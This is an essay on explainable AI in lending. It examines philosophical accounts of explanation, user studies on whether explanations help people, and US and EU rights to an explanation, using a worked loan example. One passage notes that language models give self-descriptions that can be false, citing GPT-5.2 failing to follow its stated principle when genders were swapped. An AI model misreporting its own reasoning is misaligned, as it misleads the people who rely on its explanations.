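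One network, for example, distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. The explanation "The network believes that snow indicates a wolf" is short and predicts how the network will classify other pictures. It also gives us grounds to reject the classification, because snow isn't a property of wolves. Zerilli adds that we assess people the same way. To judge a council's ban on tall buildings, we ask what its members believed and wanted rather than scan their brains. A model's explanations should predict its behaviour at least as well as human officials' explanations predict theirs, but we shouldn't demand a complete account of the model's workings.

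Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects this under both main views of what a reason explanation is. On the first view, a reason explanation refers to states or dispositions in the decision-maker. Graff thinks it unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to regarding something as a reason. On the second view, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. This would require us to answer further questions accurately, such as why a missing guarantor should count against anyone, and to assume that the model has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff thinks black-box models don't meet these conditions, and that explainable AI is better described as providing causal explanations.

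Much of Zerilli's argument still holds despite this objection because it doesn't depend on the model having beliefs. "The model refuses anyone with a low income and no guarantor" is as short as "the model believes that such people are bad risks" and makes a more definite prediction. Zerilli accepts that explanations without beliefs or goals may also be enough if they are brief and predictive. Ben can therefore use his sufficient subset to challenge the refusal without deciding whether the model has reasons.

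Two of Zerilli's assumptions are harder to accept for language models. The first is that machine-learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can take their reasons in good faith. Zerilli had in mind classifiers, which don't write statements about themselves. Language models do, and those statements can be false whether or not the model has anything like a motive. The second is that we can hold models to the same standard as people. If a loan officer tells Ben that he only needs a guarantor, then refuses him again after he finds one, Ben can complain, so the officer has some reason to stick to what they said. GPT-5.2 didn't follow its stated principle when the men and women changed places.

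Graff's argument seems right about the lender's original classifier, since its rule contains no reason why a guarantor should matter. It is less decisive for language models, which can give reasons at any length, but it is hard to establish whether those reasons are accurate. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal that we should attribute beliefs to a model on the basis of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, rather than a single statement. Suppose a model writes that guarantors matter because they reduce the lender's losses. We could check whether it also gives weight to collateral, and whether it ignores a guarantor who is bankrupt. If it passed many such tests, it would be harder to deny that it had recognisable concerns, at least on the second view.

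Other philosophers defend reason explanations on practical grounds. Schmidt and Baum, whose work with two co-authors Graff criticizes, argue that a person who makes a decision with a system's help can be responsible for that decision only if they have an explanation of the system's recommendation. They think reason explanations suit this purpose especially well. But a fact can be a good reason for the loan officer even if it wasn't the model's reason. If the model recommends refusing Ben and the officer disagrees, the officer can weigh the facts in "low income and no guarantor" and decide whether they justify a refusal. If the officer then refuses him, the reasons are the officer's own, and Ben can ask the officer why a guarantor matters.

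## Testing whether the recipient understands the model

Ben could repeat "low income and no guarantor" and still expect the model to refuse him after a pay rise. He would have a correct explanation of why it refused him without understanding the model. Some philosophers therefore treat understanding as the real aim, and judge an explanation by whether it helps someone understand the model.

### Understanding without a strictly true explanation

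Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that an explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, and that nobody can give a true explanation of a black box's individual decisions. Understanding is less demanding. A subway map gets distances and tunnel paths wrong, but passengers can plan journeys with it because the lines, stations and intersections are right. A simplified copy of a black box could similarly help people, provided it is as faithful as possible and open about its limits.

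The claim about truth seems too strong for sufficient subsets, since a solver can prove that some of them suffice. But Páez also thinks understanding takes more than a true reason. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but they don't understand why if they can't say what would happen after a huge volcanic eruption. On this view, Ben can't understand his refusal without some grasp of how the model treats other applicants, and his subset gives him only a little of that.

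Páez doubts that people can gain this grasp by trying out different inputs, because they would be generalising from a few cases. That doubt is reasonable for a network with hundreds of features, but not for the lender's model, whose behaviour Ben could learn completely by trying all sixteen forms.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also puts understanding first, but answers different critics, who say that many post hoc methods produce rationalisations. One such method is LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour near one input. The sum works nothing like the original model and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent their targets, yet scientists learn a great deal from them. The two philosophers therefore mostly agree that useful falsehoods can produce understanding.

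Other philosophers object that nobody can understand why something happened by believing a falsehood about it. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man who thinks vandals burned down his house doesn't understand why it burned down, because the cause was faulty wiring. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to work out why a bridge collapsed. I think both examples are right, because the errors in Newton's theory made no difference to the bridge's collapse, while the man is wrong about what caused the fire.

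### When a subset idealises and when it deceives

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks the same question about scientific models. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. At low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly matter, so the false assumption helps physicists see what does matter. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This simplification saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped it.

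One way to test an explanation is a rule that Sullivan calls elimination. Let I be the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Then removing any of them, in any combination, must leave the decision unchanged:

M(x without Y) = M(x) for every Y ⊆ I

This rule is close to a sufficiency test, but stricter than the baseline version, which removes all of I at once. In the beer review where a good smell and a bad taste cancelled out, the subset passes the baseline test but fails elimination, because removing only "good" lowers the score. Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captured this rule. A robust sufficiency test captures it if the test's range includes every combination of actual and masked values.

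An explanation that cites a robustly sufficient subset is incomplete but not false. It can still deceive, for the same reason Sullivan gives about counterfactual explanations. Each one may be true, but somebody has picked it from many others as the one that matters. Whether the choice is good depends on its purpose. "Your guarantor was enough" is a harmless simplification if Ana is facing a pay cut and wants to know whether the model would still approve her. But the lender that mentions a clean record to avoid mentioning a favoured postcode deceives anyone who wants to contest its policy, although every letter it sends is true.

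The audience also matters, because physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law breaks down, but Ana doesn't know what her letter omits. The lender could add that another set of facts on her form would also have been enough. Without that warning, the letter could mislead her even if nobody intended it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes deliberate deception from deception that comes from a method's limitations and people's biases. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues add that people tend to trust explanations too much, so even explanations that follow best practice can mislead them.

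Oh (2024) is more optimistic. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* accepts approximate explanations if they come with stated limits and researchers test them against evidence. But Oh is defending scientists who use models to study nature. If an approximate explanation suggests a false hypothesis about a disease, a later experiment can expose it. Ben is asking about the model itself, and no later experiment will correct the lender's letter.

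### Whether a complete and readable explanation is possible

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things can't all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is readable, and the explanation is completely faithful. The proof rests on an inequality:

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the AI assigns to output y for input x, so the first term is small when the AI assigns the right output a high probability. The explanation e has |e| characters, each taking at most L bits. C(y | x), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c is the same for every AI, input and output.

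A computer can calculate the AI's probabilities from a completely faithful explanation, and then needs only a few extra bits to pick out a likely output y. The explanation and those bits together are a program that produces y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. If the right outputs are complex and the AI is good at producing them, the explanation must be long.

In the theorem, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any desired precision. Length is the only measure of readability, on the grounds that people can't read or remember a very long explanation. The theorem doesn't account for how long the calculations take. Nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment in practice, so Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the theorem's limit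 to matter.

They conclude that developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This is sensible advice, but the inequality supports it less than it might seem. A program can always produce an output by containing a copy of it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a one-page chatbot reply, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than a page. The limit is more serious if we treat a model's replies to a huge number of prompts as one long output. A model that has learned millions of unrelated facts can't have a short description that reproduces all of them.

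The theorem requires almost nothing for a loan decision, because "approve" and "refuse" are both trivial to produce. The statement "The model refuses Ben with probability 1" explains nothing, yet it counts as a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on his form.

Nor does the theorem rule out short, true, partial explanations such as Ben's subset. Giving up completeness doesn't mean accepting falsehoods.

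### How researchers measure understanding

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for identifying fake reviews, warns against explanations that are faithful to the model but that nobody can use, and against readable ones with only a weak connection to what the model did. Researchers have to test people to detect the first problem, and they use several measures that are easy to confuse.

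| Measure | What participants do | How they could do well without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | say what the model will do with a new input | by applying a rule they were given, or by guessing the sensible answer |
| Error detection | judge whether the model's output is wrong | by knowing the subject |
| Later decisions | do the task themselves without help | by learning the task |
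| Self-report | say whether the explanation helped | by finding it persuasive |

Prediction is the closest of these to what Ben needs, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it in 2018 to test anchors, their rules for probabilistic sufficiency. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions, then saw one explanation, and later a second, from either Anchors or LIME. Before and after each round, they predicted the model's output for new cases. They were asked to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

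In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of cases the students attempted, and the second is the share of those attempts that were correct.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 80%, 55% | 89%, 68% | 43%, 100% |
| Re-arrest after prison | 64%, 83% | 55%, 98% | 25%, 98% |
| Questions about a first picture | 40%, 62% | 72%, 58% | 32%, 93% |
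| Questions about a second picture | 31%, 68% | 54%, 76% | 27%, 99% |

Students with an anchor answered about twice as fast as students with LIME and were nearly always right when they answered, but they answered much less often. Multiplying how often students answered by how often those answers were right gives the approximate share of all cases they predicted correctly, which was between 24% and 43% with an anchor and between 41% and 61% with LIME. On re-arrests, students with no explanation predicted about 53% correctly, more than twice the share with an anchor.

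Which result is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. An anchor usefully helps people recognise when they don't know what the model will do. However, the method selects rules that are right at least 95% of the time, so anyone who applies one literally will be right about that often. The students' high accuracy therefore shows that they could follow an if-then rule, which is much less than understanding the model. After a second anchor, they attempted 62% of the income cases but got only 87% of those right, slightly below the 90% for two LIME explanations.

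A single rule also covers few cases. In a simulation with the re-arrest data, a randomly chosen anchor applied to 4.8% of new cases on average, while ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible together applied to about half. Someone who needs to understand a whole model would do better with several well-chosen subsets than with the single subset for their own case.

Explanations don't always help people predict a model, as the experiment with GPT-4's explanations of its own answers showed.

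### Deciding better afterwards

An explanation can also improve people's own decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments by comparing what explanations could add with what people could already do. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other experiment, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most of the explanations added almost nothing to what they could work out alone. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, to find out what they are missing.

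*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit lasts once people no longer have the AI's help. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI chose pilates for her. An ordinary explanation listed every reason for that choice, while a contrastive one noted that many people would choose resistance training and explained only why pilates was better for flexibility.

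Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The analysis covered 628 people and adjusted the final scores for how well they had done at the start.

| Condition | Correct on the final questions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive, with a randomly chosen foil | 41% |
| Contrastive, with the participant's own choice as the foil | 43% |
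| Contrastive, with the choice that a model of human answers predicted | 47% |

The predicted foil produced significantly more learning than the ordinary explanation, although the difference was less than half a question out of five. Its advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant, so it isn't clear how much choosing the right foil matters. The comparison with no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the four AI conditions, which could have made those conditions look better.

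Participants learned to choose exercises, not to predict the AI. The AI was a simulation set to be right 71.4% of the time. A loan officer who learned the same way might judge borrowers better without understanding the lender's model any better.

### Preferring an explanation, and trusting it

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. BDI agents are programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so they are closer to the lender's written rule than to a neural network. The analysis covered 104 people, who read about three situations with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone.

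People preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. They reported understanding the system better in only one of the six situations.

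In two situations, people who had read a full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. That is a bad result if the system acted correctly, but a good explanation of a bad decision should reduce confidence. The experiment measured only what people said about the systems and didn't test whether they could predict what the systems would do.

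A badly chosen foil may explain some of the mixed preferences. In one situation, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which people may have wanted to know.

Trust is easier to interpret when researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

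| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

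The last column is what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase it, but by their measure it was highest when people saw no explanation. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, about four more in a hundred. With roughly 100 wrong answers per condition and no significance tests in the main results, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. From these figures, arguments on both sides do seem to help people reject wrong answers.

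People's feeling that an explanation helped them is poor evidence that it did. They most often said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning), even though a different model had written that argument afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't.

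Better error detection may not show that people understand the first model, because the arguments for and against also came from the second model and could improve people's judgement without describing how the first one worked.

### A test for Ana

Of these experiments, only the one on anchors gave people sufficient subsets and had them predict the model's output. The subsets allowed exceptions, and the participants knew some machine learning and weren't awaiting a decision about their own lives. The experiment didn't compare one subset with a complete list, or test whether people wrongly conclude that a sufficient feature is also necessary.

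A lender could test for that mistake with a few questions. Suppose Ana has read that her guarantor was enough for approval.

| What would the model do if... | What she can conclude from the letter | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| her income fell but she kept her guarantor? | approve | approve |
| she lost her guarantor and nothing else changed? | she can't tell | approve |
| she lost her guarantor and her income fell? | she can't tell | refuse |

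The test should offer "I can't tell" as an answer and count it as correct for the last two questions. If Ana answers "refuse" to the second, the letter has misled her despite being true. If she answers "refuse" only to the third, she is right about the model, but she guessed.

The lender could then give other applicants both of Ana's subsets and tell them there are no others. This would give them enough information to answer all three questions. Comparing their answers with those of people who saw one subset, the whole rule or nothing would show how much each explanation adds. Asking the same questions a month later would show how much people remember.

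## Explanations owed by law to people affected by a decision

The law may require the lender to explain why it refused Ben a loan, even if it would rather not. The United States and the European Union both give people in his position a right to some explanation, but they differ in which questions people can ask.

| Law | Who can ask | What they can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (United States) | people a lender turns down | What were the main reasons? |
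| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU) | people subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | How did you get from my data to this result? |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | people who think a decision based on a high-risk AI system has harmed their health, safety or rights | What part did the system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? |

A sufficient subset doesn't quite answer any of these questions. Ana might want to ask the question it does answer, but Regulation B gives her no right to reasons because the lender approved her.

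### Principal reasons in American credit law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's wording, which rules out answers such as "internal standards" or a failure to reach the qualifying score. Ben's lender therefore can't just write that he "did not meet our lending criteria".

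Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include all the principal ones. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ben's letter could legally read "income, guarantor". He would not learn that the two facts together were enough for the refusal, or that changing either would have got him the loan.

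For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, and allows other methods that produce similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

We can try the first method by turning the lender's rule into points. A high income earns one point, a clean record one and a guarantor two, and an applicant needs two points to pass. This gives the same decisions as before. If all forms are equally common, applicants with exactly two points average 0.5 for income, 0.5 for record and 1 for guarantor. Ben has 0, 1 and 0, so he falls short by 1 on guarantor and 0.5 on income. The letter therefore lists guarantor and income, the same two facts as his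 sufficient subset.

The results differ for Evan, who has a low income, a bad record and no guarantor.

| Method | Ben | Evan |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient subsets | income and guarantor | income and guarantor; record and guarantor |
| Contrastive subsets | income; guarantor | guarantor; income and record |
| Ranking by shortfall | guarantor (1), income (0.5) | guarantor (1), income (0.5), record (0.5) |

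If the lender sent Evan only "low income and no guarantor", those reasons would be a correct sufficient subset, but they would omit his record, which counted against him exactly as much as his income did. The lender might therefore break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. His smallest contrastive subset would omit both his income and his record.

The ranking has a different weakness, which is that it depends on who else applies. Suppose only one applicant in a hundred has a guarantor, and nothing else changes. The averages at the pass mark become 0.99 for income, 0.99 for record and 0.02 for guarantor. The ranking now puts income as by far the main reason for Ben's refusal and gives the missing guarantor almost no weight, although a guarantor would still have got him the loan. His sufficient and contrastive subsets stay the same, because they depend only on the rule and his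 form.

The requirement that the lender "actually considered" a factor can also exclude part of a sufficient subset. Suppose the program checks for a guarantor, then income, and reads the applicant's record only if the income is high. Evan has no guarantor and a low income, so the program refuses him without reading his record. "Bad record and no guarantor" is still sufficient for his refusal, but on a natural reading of the commentary, his record can't be one of the reasons.

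The reasons a lender must legally give match a sufficient subset most closely when the denial is automatic. If a lender refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy, and refuses an applicant on that ground, it must disclose the bankruptcy. The match is looser when a person also takes part in the decision. If a model neither approves nor refuses Ben, and a loan officer then refuses him, the lender must give reasons from both stages. A subset of inputs that was sufficient for the referral would be only part of those reasons.

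The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on these notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025. In one of them, about complex algorithms, the agency had warned lenders that a model's complexity didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. Lenders must still give those reasons because the withdrawal didn't change the regulation.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

In the leading European case, a phone operator refused a woman in Austria, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. According to the Viennese court that later heard the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted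 the refusal.

An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get her data, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the explanation against other cases.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision.

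Erasmus and colleagues would count a network's full list of weights as an explanation, though one that is hard to understand. Under this ruling, a lender would not meet its duty by handing over such a list. The words "actually applied" also rule out an easily understood account of some other procedure, such as a simplified copy of the model that uses different features.

The ruling requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their personal data the system used. Ben's subset doesn't do this, because it omits his repayment record. The model used that record in the sense that a high income would have helped him only because the record was clean.

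The Court also held that the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. This permits a counterfactual explanation without requiring one, and leaves the decision to the national court. The word "extent" suggests more than one counterfactual. For Ben, a good answer might be "A high income or a guarantor would have got you approved, but no change to your record alone would have." The first half comes from his contrastive subsets and the second from his sufficient subset.

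A company that claims information is a trade secret must still give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court applied the same procedure to other people's personal data, and ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge might therefore check the lender's whole model while Ben gets only a summary.

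If a clerk failed to enter Ben's guarantor, a different part of the same GDPR article gives him the right to see his data and check that they are correct. No explanation of the model can replace that right.

The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation when the 2026 changes to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

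### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer uses a model's score but makes the decision, Ben may need Article 86 instead. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements when an organisation makes a significant decision based on output from certain high-risk systems. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk.

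A sufficient subset of the model's inputs can describe one of those elements, but not the system's role. Ben would also need to know whether the officer could overrule the model, and perhaps how often that happens.

Article 86 already applies, although the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU published in July 2026, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. For systems like the lender's, the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

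However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 against the lender before then. Ben could reply that the legislators postponed particular sections but not this right. The amended timetable doesn't resolve the question, so a court may have to decide it.

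Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, infers in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the article does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. BEUC still wants the Court's reasoning in CK's case to guide how companies apply Article 86. It also wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise violations of the Act, such as missing human oversight, which no subset of Ben's form could reveal.

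### Hidden assumptions in short explanations

American principal reasons and European counterfactuals both mention a few features and leave out the rest. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook. Applied to Ben, these are:

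- **A change on the form corresponds to something he can do.** "A high income" is a result, and the letter doesn't tell him how to achieve it.
- **The lender's data show which changes are comparable.** The spread of incomes in its files can't show whether earning £9,000 more would be harder for Ben than finding a guarantor.
- **The features matter only to this decision.** If his mother becomes his guarantor, she may have to repay his debt.
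- **The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.** Monotonic means that more of a good thing never hurts. Ben could follow the advice for a year and then find that the lender has retrained the model.

The lender could help make the last assumption true by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. The others are harder to deal with, because the lender would have to know a great deal about Ben's life to choose the most useful advice. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here. These explanations are meant to respect people's autonomy, but making them more useful may require the lender to intrude on people's lives or decide for them what matters.

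They also object that the lender has too much power over which features to mention. The objection applies equally to sufficient subsets, even though a subset describes a past decision and doesn't recommend anything. Revealing more would limit that power but also make it easier for outsiders to reconstruct a model that the lender wants to keep secret. If the model is as simple as the one Ben's lender uses, publishing the whole rule removes the need to choose features, and the lender loses only secrecy.

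### Why anyone might be owed an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to pursue their own goals within institutions that have power over them, and to represent their interests to decision-makers. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid. Ben needs to know the lender's rules in advance to plan his finances, and afterwards to spot a mistake or object to unfair treatment. Vredenburgh argues that explanations are necessary to protect this interest and that the burden they impose is tolerable.

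She thinks people are owed two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation gives the rules that led from the facts about a person to the outcome, and a normative one gives the reasons for having those rules. Ben's subset is only part of a causal explanation. It helps him contest a mistaken entry, but it does little to help him plan and gives none of the lender's reasons for its policy.

Elanor Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the aims behind the right to explanation call for explanations that are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and suggests judging the systems by their outcomes instead. This objection is serious for large neural networks, but not for a lender that could have used a readable rule, where it may even be a reason to require one.

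Judging outcomes is also better for finding some kinds of unfairness, because an auditor with thousands of decisions can see patterns that Ben can't see in one letter. But an audit doesn't help Ben correct his form or decide whether to look for a guarantor, so it seems better to have both audits and explanations.

People may also game a rule once they know it. For example, applicants might pay strangers to pose as guarantors. This risk is a reason to check guarantors and perhaps to keep some fraud tests secret. It is a weaker reason to hide the role of income, since an applicant who really earns more has not cheated.

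The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom BEUC quotes, says that people's other rights often determine what they need to be told. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors went into the decision. This is close to van Fraassen's view that the question determines what counts as an answer, except that here the law helps determine the question.

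### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Showing what led the lender to refuse Ben explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, which would require showing that the refusal was acceptable. American law treats explanation and justification as separate duties. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must accurately disclose a real reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness, but the lender doesn't have to defend using that factor in the notice.

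An explanation can still help someone challenge a justification, as in Zerilli's example of a network that used snow to identify wolves. If Ben's subset were "lives in this postcode", he would have good reason to complain. But a subset that sounds reasonable doesn't show that the rule is fair.

Suppose two groups of applicants have the same incomes and records, and a quarter of each group has both a high income and a clean record. In the first group, 40% have a guarantor, perhaps because their families are wealthier, while 10% in the second do. If guarantors are equally common at every level of income and record within each group, the lender's rule approves 55% of the first group and 32.5% of the second. Every refused applicant in either group can get a correct sufficient subset, and none of these subsets includes group membership.

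Whether the difference is unfair depends on facts that aren't on anyone's form, such as how much guarantors reduce the lender's losses and whether another rule would work as well and produce a smaller gap. American lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact, a challenge to a rule that is neutral on paper but disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

The CFPB has recently made disparate-impact claims harder to bring. It removed the provisions supporting them from Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). None of the three main changes in the summary concerns the duty to give reasons. Two civil rights and community organisations sued over the new rule on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued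 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group representing them. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

An applicant in the second group can therefore still learn that a missing guarantor counted against them, but may find it harder to challenge the lender for giving guarantors so much weight. For that challenge, they would also need the approval rates for both groups, which the lender doesn't have to include in a refusal letter.
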